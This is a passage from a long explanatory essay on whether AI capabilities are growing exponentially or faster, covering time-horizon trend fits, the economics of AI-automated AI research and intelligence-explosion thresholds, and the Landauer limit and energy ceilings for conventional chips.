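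Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Fifteen points is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so a steady 14 or 15 points a year is exponential growth in those odds. Under Kurzweil's double exponential, the yearly gain would keep rising, but the index shows one change of slope followed by a constant rate.

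The change came around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Lewis proposes that the change could instead come from the tests. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the new models are strongest, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's test also mixes sources, with its shortest tasks coming from a different collection than most of the longer ones. The same distortion could therefore affect both measures, so their agreement may not confirm that growth sped up. Lewis cites WeirdML, a single benchmark that shows no acceleration, as support, though he considers his explanation far from proven. If he is right, the growth rate may have been constant.

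A second increase may have begun more recently. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's own benchmark index and reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes most of the speedup to the use of AI in research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) explains why Epoch's public data could miss it. Someone looking only at released models could still read the record as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate, but Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

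This is the best evidence so far that growth in AI ability is still accelerating, but it comes from one company and covers about one year. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion. Two increases in the growth rate within about two years would be closer to Kurzweil's view than to a constant rate, but they would look more like the sudden steps in the price of computing than his smooth curve.

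### The jolting hypothesis

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes a formal test for acceleration. The first derivative of a measure of ability is the speed of improvement, the second is the acceleration, and the third is the rate at which the acceleration changes. Orban calls a positive third derivative a "jolt" and uses it to define super-exponential growth.

An ordinary exponential passes this test because the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is, yet its proportional growth rate never changes. The curve t³ also passes, with a third derivative of 6, although its proportional growth rate falls steadily. A logistic S-curve passes until it reaches 21% of its ceiling, and again above 79%, when growth is slowing. Orban acknowledges that a jolt does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, but this means his criterion cannot distinguish his hypothesis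 from the views it is meant to challenge.

He also gives the formula C‴C/(C′C″), which would work better. It equals 1 for every exponential, 3 for the hyperbola 1/(T − t) and 1/3 for t³, so a value above 1 would be informative. A simpler test is whether the curve bends upward on a logarithmic scale.

Orban tested his method only on simulated data, so his paper provides no evidence that AI ability is growing super-exponentially. The method detected 95% of jolts when there was little noise and 85% when there was a lot, while false alarms rose from 5% to 15%. Real data would be a hard test, because each successive derivative magnifies measurement error, and METR's errors are already a factor of two or more in each direction.

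### Why horizons might grow super-exponentially

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a reason to expect doubling times to shrink. Going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires many new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. But a worker who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. An AI that could match people on projects of any length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so if such an AI is ever built, progress must have outpaced the trend at some point.

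In the super-exponential version of the group's 2025 forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, the horizon H after a time t is

H = H0·(1 − t/(10T))^(−6.6)

where H0 is the starting horizon. This is hyperbolic growth, the solution of dx/dt = x^a with a of about 1.15, apart from a constant. The horizon becomes infinite at t = 10T. Here the infinity is not physically absurd, because it means only that task length no longer limits what the AI can do.

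The table starts from a time horizon of five hours in November 2025, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.5, and the first doubling takes four months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| November 2027 | 320 hours | 1 year |
| November 2028 | 1.3 years | 9,500 years |
| March 2029 | 2.6 years | infinite |

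The reported horizon of about a working week in late 2026 fits the forecasts in both columns. A year later, those forecasts would differ more than sixfold.

One weakness of the equation is that the date it reaches infinity doesn't depend on H0, so starting from five seconds instead of five hours also gives March 2029. The date depends entirely on the first doubling time and the assumed 10%, which nobody has measured. At 5%, the date would be July 2032.

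Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provide a way to check the argument about skills. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models to estimate how task difficulty for AI varies with the time people need. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Elsewhere, difficulty rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of length. If longer tasks needed ever fewer new skills, difficulty should level off for the longest tasks, but it doesn't within METR's range of up to about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship could become flat or steep beyond that range, so the argument could still hold for tasks that take months, but the tasks METR had tested by then don't support it.

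The trend over time doesn't settle which curve is right either. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a statistical reanalysis that included models up to December 2025, found that exponential, super-exponential and saturating curves fitted about equally well. The choice of curve matters less for some forecasts than one might expect. Moss gives 95% intervals for when the horizon would reach 125 years, a level he connects with the AI Futures Project's idea of fully automated coding. The interval is June 2031 to October 2033 for the exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 for one of the super-exponential curves.

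### S-curves fitted to the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. METR had found no sign of a slowdown and regards S-curve fits made this early as unreliable.

The best horizons were 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes that August, so the ceiling of this curve should be roughly three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that ceiling in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, with a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling.

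The early ceiling is partly a result of how Ge and colleagues fitted the curve. They minimized errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a two-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon, and the last few models largely determine the curve. METR instead minimizes errors on a logarithmic scale.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which multiplies two S-curves. One represents the basic language model, with an inflection point in November 2024, and the other represents its ability to reason, with an inflection point in June 2026. Their product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off. As with Kurzweil's paradigms, growth continues only if new breakthroughs arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave open whether they will.

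The second model stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. A horizon of a working week is well above both. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR's November measurements show no such slowdown yet, though the forecast covers another year.

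These failures count only against particular ceilings. Moss's saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, and no measurement so far contradicts it. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass a working month by about mid-2027, and Moss's curve will have failed too.

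## Can AI that does AI research make growth accelerate?

The loop between population and ideas broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that does research could restore it, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make, so growth accelerates only if AI's research ability rises faster than research gets harder.

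This feedback is often called recursive self-improvement. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill report that some people use the term for any contribution AI makes to its own development, while others reserve it for fully autonomous development or for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. AI already contributes to its own development, so the substantive disagreement is about how strong the feedback is.

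### When growth explodes and when it fades

Jones's equation for research gives a precise threshold:

growth rate of A = E^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. E is research effort, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. In units that make E equal to A,

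growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. This is the equation dx/dt = x^a again, with a = 1 + λ − β. The table shows A for λ = 1 and three values of β.

| Time t | β = 0.5 (explosive) | β = 1 (exponential) | β = 1.5 (fading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
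| 1.5 | 16 | 4.48 | 3.06 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.69 | 3.80 |
| 2 | infinite | 7.39 | 4 |

The three solutions are 1/(1 − t/2)², e^t and (1 + t/2)². If efficiency starts out tripling every year, one unit of time is about 11 months, and the explosive case reaches infinity after 22 months. In the fading case, efficiency has only quadrupled by then, though it keeps rising without limit.

Economists usually express the threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion. While growth is steady, r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, so researchers can estimate it by dividing the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort. The speed of an explosion depends on the difference λ − β, not on r. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but A becomes infinite at t = 2 in the first case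 and at t = 10 in the second.

### Estimates of the ratio for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared methods of estimating r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They estimated r to be a little below 1 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually complete development records. Their estimates for other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1 but had wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, drew on this work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that improvements in software alone could plausibly cause an intelligence explosion. In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

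The range is wide mainly because nobody has good records of research effort. For language models, researchers have estimated it by counting published papers on language processing. That count leaves out ideas borrowed from other areas of AI and most of the unpublished work inside companies. Computing power for experiments also grew quickly over the same years, and may account for some of the progress credited to additional researchers.

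Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider r above 1 likely enough that governments should prepare for it. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced models today, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. According to Dong's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, they cite central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

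That timing needs either a high r or fast initial growth. With λ = 1 and efficiency tripling each year at first, progress in the equation becomes ten times as fast after 1.7 years if r is 1.9, but after 4.9 years if r is 1.2. For this to take a year and a half with r at 1.2, efficiency would have to start out growing more than three times as fast. Suddenly adding millions of AI researchers might achieve that, but only if they have enough computing power for their experiments. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

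### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers learn what works largely by training models and measuring the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, and that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

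Those shares matter because a company that spends its money efficiently should get about a third of its results from whatever makes up a third of its costs. Let L be the number of researchers, human or AI, and C the computing power for experiments. A simple formula with these shares is

E = L^(1/3)·C^(2/3)

If C is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. Software would then improve explosively only if r were above 3 instead of above 1, and most of the estimates are lower than that. The limit is stricter if researchers can't work without experiments. For example, if E = 2LC/(L + C) and L and C start out equal, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research effort.

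Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which kind of formula is right by studying how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computing as the prices of each changed. Researchers and computing appeared easy to substitute for each other when they assumed experiments could stay the same size, but almost impossible to substitute when they assumed experiments had to grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

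Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If that amount halves, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so C effectively rises with A and the threshold returns to r = 1. Capable researchers can also choose their experiments better and stop bad ones early. The reply depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so many of the most valuable improvements help only at large scale.

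Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which a model's ability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used to train it and A is the quality of its software. Better software helps only until A reaches T, and after that ability can't rise until the company buys more chips. But they offer a more hopeful explanation of Gundlach's result. Companies may have developed software that works best at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

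Computing power seems to be scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, security restrictions on the company's Astra model cut the computing power that researchers used for experiments with that class of model by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had many other experiments to run and too few chips to run them.

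The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which help produce even more capable AI. This is Kurzweil's second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can push total feedback over the threshold even if software improvements alone can't. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. However, investors still pay for much of this expansion, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

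### The steps that people still do

If AI does only part of the research, the rest limits the overall speed. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to programs that run on many processors at once. If a fraction p of the work becomes instantaneous and the remainder takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1/(1 − p)

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 80% makes it five times as fast. A hundredfold speedup requires 99%.

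Anthropic has met this problem in its own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's AI model Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. High-level planning still makes up a tiny fraction of the text OpenAI's coding agents produce.

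AI may also be much better at some kinds of improvement than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes a program to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. In this model, a company that starts using such agents gets a burst of easy improvements, and then progress depends on people again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most helpful where it can easily check results, for example in making existing programs run faster. Those gains can be limited. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, optimization can at most double its speed.

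Defenders of an explosion reply that the remaining steps are targets for automation too. When code review holds everyone up, a company has a strong incentive to build AI that reviews code, and people can move to whatever work is left. This is a good reason to expect the automated share to rise, but a weaker reason to expect it to reach 99%, because the last steps may include judging which research is worth doing, where success is slow to appear and hard to measure.

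### Training takes time

In the equations, every improvement immediately makes AI a better researcher. But a company has to train and test a new model before it can use it, which often takes months. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. If every generation of AI takes six months, ability is finite at every date, even if successive generations are 10, 100 and 10,000 times better than the ones before. To reach infinity, the intervals would have to keep shrinking, for example by halving from six months to three months to six weeks and so on, so that infinitely many generations fit into one year.

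Developers could shorten the intervals between model generations by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If software becomes 100 times as efficient, a company can finish training in a tenth of the time and still give the new model ten times as much effective computing. Developers can also improve a model between full training runs by training it further or giving it better tools. But faster training leaves less of the efficiency gain for making the model more capable, and safety tests and long experiments set a minimum time for each generation. This delay makes a true singularity implausible, but growth could still accelerate greatly, since eight halvings would reduce a six-month cycle to less than a day.

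### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that belief in an intelligence explosion goes far beyond the evidence. The singularity hypothesis holds that AI will improve its own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks its defenders need unusually strong evidence because sustained acceleration is rare.

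He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical resources are finite. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear improvement.

Thorstad also criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if people can build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one more intelligent still, and so on. The argument depends on each increase in intelligence bringing at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that this might hold for a few steps and then fail, and that defenders have given little evidence that it would hold for many.

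Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find is weaker than it looks, because growth can still explode as long as λ is greater than β. Computer chips are the best-known example of falling research productivity, yet Bloom and colleagues' figures for them give an r of about 5. For the whole US economy, r is only about 0.4, which supports Thorstad.

The argument from chess has a similar problem, because neither chess ratings nor the odds of winning measure how much more research a better model can do. When ratings rise linearly, the odds of winning rise exponentially. Physical limits would eventually stop growth, but they are evidence against a large acceleration only if they are close.

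Thorstad's request for evidence about many successive steps is harder to answer. All the estimates of r come from the past, when people did the research, and r could fall as the best ideas run out. If it falls below 1, an explosion that has already begun will fade. However, even one year that brought several years' worth of progress would be an extraordinary change. Thorstad's objections are weaker against a short burst like this than against the open-ended growth he had in mind.

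### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies. The table shows measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported. Cunningham and colleagues collected several of them.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
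| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | about 8 (spring 2026) |
| Anthropic | How often its AI made a better research decision than a person | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Workdays of AI agents per workday of human researchers | under 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing that its coding agents use, relative to the start | 1 | 100 (six months later, July 2026) |

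The rise from 1% to 26% is weak evidence of how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. Anthropic also had its own models rate the work. Code and agent time are inputs to research, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, as judged by another AI system. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.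 OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures. Naam is more sceptical and found little recent growth in the length of tasks that OpenAI's models complete reliably inside the company.

Public tests also show rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. However, reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one, because the original researchers have already chosen the question and the method.

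People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a good reason to treat such estimates as too high.

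### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures into a rough estimate of the feedback's strength. They multiplied three numbers, and growth accelerates without any further outside help if the product is above 1:

strength = r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software progress)

The index is Epoch's Capabilities Index. The calculation uses r = 1 because software efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments had all roughly tripled each year. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, which is a rise of one unit in its natural logarithm, adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or a gain in research effort of about 15% per point.

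To see whether AI had reached it, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point and a feedback strength of about 0.56. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. Published estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency vary widely, and several cover only part of the training process. The next table applies the same method to four of them, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

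| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain per index point at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, a gain of 9% per point is already above the threshold. But the 9% assumes a fourfold gain in productivity, which is almost certainly an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and covers only people's part of the research. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in every row.

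The 9% is also an average over more than a year, during which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would be 19% per point. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right, since plausible changes to the inputs move the result to either side of the threshold.

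Feedback below the threshold can still make growth faster. Suppose outside inputs, such as more researchers and chips, would support a steady growth rate by themselves. Feedback of strength s eventually multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − s). The rate more than doubles at 0.56 and rises tenfold at 0.9, but in both cases it then stays constant. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but feedback of about 0.47 could produce the same increase, so the finding is not enough to show that an explosion has begun.

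*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model and adds that feedback can cross the threshold before growth visibly accelerates. The threshold can also apply to the whole industry. Suppose each of two companies has feedback of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined feedback is 1.1, which is above the threshold.

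Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing for AI would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, because an AI could build its successor without making progress much faster.

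Even an explosion in AI software might not spread to technology as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become very good at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check, but improve slowly at tasks that require scarce data or experience of the physical world. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

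## The least energy a computation can use

AI that does research needs computing power, and chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The amount of computation a power station can support therefore depends on the energy each operation uses. Physics sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. Today's chips use millions of times more than this minimum, and conventional designs will probably stop improving long before they reach it.

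### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer pointed out that computers constantly discard information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show whether the inputs were 00, 01 or 10. The laws of motion never lose information, because two different states of a closed system always lead to two different later states. So when a computer turns two possible states of a memory into one, the difference has to pass into something else, usually the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat.

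A box containing one gas molecule shows how much heat this takes. Let the molecule represent 0 when it is in the left half of the box and 1 when it is in the right half. To reset the bit to 0 without looking, you can slide a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. One molecule in a volume v at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the whole box V down to V/2, gives the work:

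work = kT·(ln V − ln(V/2)) = kT ln 2

If the piston moves slowly, the gas stays at the same temperature and its energy doesn't change, so all the work leaves as heat. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. At that temperature, a computer using one watt could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second.

The limit applies only to erasing information. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) gives copying as an example of a step that needs no minimum energy. Adding x to a blank register copies x, and subtracting x clears the copy, so each step undoes the other. Wiping the copy without using x releases heat that subtraction could have avoided.

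Some philosophers of physics dispute Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton imagined a machine that detects whether a molecule is on the left or the right, then runs one of two programs to extract work from it. Each program is written for one known value of the bit, so it seems able to reset the bit without using energy, and the machine would then turn heat into work without limit. Bennett replies that both programs must return to the same starting instruction. After that, the machine's state no longer shows which program it ran, so the return erases a bit. He accepts another of their objections, that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law of thermodynamics. That dependence makes the limit on computing more secure, because a computer that beat the limit would also break the second law.

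### Experiments on single particles

Nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years, because the heat involved is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an experiment that used a microscopic particle as a one-bit memory. The particle sat in one of two energy wells, which represented 0 and 1, and a barrier between them kept it there. To erase the bit, the experimenters manipulated the wells so that the particle ended up in a chosen one, wherever it had started. When they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell towards the Landauer limit and levelled off there.

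The early tests didn't always erase the bit completely, so the results needed a correction. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer avoided this with a higher barrier. A camera tracked a particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer adjusted the electric force on it every hundredth of a second to imitate two wells. Extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT. In a control experiment, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but let the particle end up in either well. The work was only 0.05 kT, which is strong evidence that the erasure itself required the work measured in the main experiment.

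The limit applies only to the average, so single erasures sometimes used less energy when the particle's random motion happened to help. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) tested the principle on tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory than a particle in water.

Erasing a bit faster takes more energy. In Jun and colleagues' experiment, the work above the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. By their fitted formula, erasing a bit in 15 seconds takes about three times the minimum work, and coming within 10% of the minimum takes about five minutes. Smaller and faster systems would need far less time, but *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015) notes that even the simplest procedure for reaching the limit exactly would take infinitely long.

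### Why chips use far more than the minimum

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy used by conventional (CMOS) chips. The table compares them with the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
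| One 16-bit calculation | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

Part of the gap exists because reliable bits take more energy. Each time thermal noise could flip a bit, the chance that it pushes the bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If every transistor had one chance to fail at each tick, limiting the chip to one error a year would take a barrier of about 64 kT, or 92 times the Landauer limit.

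Wires account for much more. A conventional chip loses CV² of energy each time it charges and discharges a wire, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that length of wire loses about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007.

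Moving data uses even more energy than calculating. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes over 500 times as much energy as one calculation with it, so chip designers try to use each number many times before fetching another.

For about three decades, engineers reduced these losses through Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues described in 1974. The method shrinks a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. If both halve, the capacitance halves and V² falls to a quarter, so each switch uses an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors fit on the chip, and each can switch twice as fast. The chip then does eight times as much work with the same power.

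Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with size. At room temperature, it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold. The theoretical minimum supply voltage is 36 millivolts, but at that level a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Practical chips need several tenths of a volt to keep leakage low and still switch quickly. With the voltage fixed, halving a transistor's dimensions only halves its switching energy, so a chip with four times as many transistors would need twice the power at the same clock speed.

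The record of energy efficiency is consistent with the end of Dennard scaling. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that, so annual growth fell from 59% to 29%. On this measure, progress in computing has slowed, contrary to Kurzweil's law.

### How far conventional chips can still improve

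To estimate the ceiling, Ho and colleagues added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q·N + c·L·N·V²

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches in one operation, c the wire's capacitance per metre, L the length of wire charged per switch, and V the voltage. They then estimated the range of values each could take in the best possible conventional chip.

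| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, c | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
| Wire per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of N comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit numbers because lower precision needs less energy. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during one operation. The highest value of N allows for control circuits and other overheads.

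Transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy when each value is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule for the maximum efficiency. At that efficiency, one operation would still release as much heat as erasing 74,000 bits at the Landauer limit.

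The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much circuitry as multiplying 4-bit ones, so Ho and colleagues divided their ceiling by 16. The result is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 more doublings. At 2.7 years per doubling, chips would reach this ceiling around 2043, about 21 years after the H100's release. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the date could be as early as 2037 or as late as 2049.

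Chips in use in 2026 have already achieved part of that possible gain. Nvidia's B200, which succeeded the H100, can perform about 2.25 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, leaving a factor of 130, or seven doublings. It performs only about four times as many 4-bit operations per joule, rather than 16 times as many, so comparing those directly with the ceiling leaves a factor of about 520, or nine doublings. Engineers could achieve part of this larger gain by building chips solely for 4-bit numbers, but such chips would be less useful for other work.

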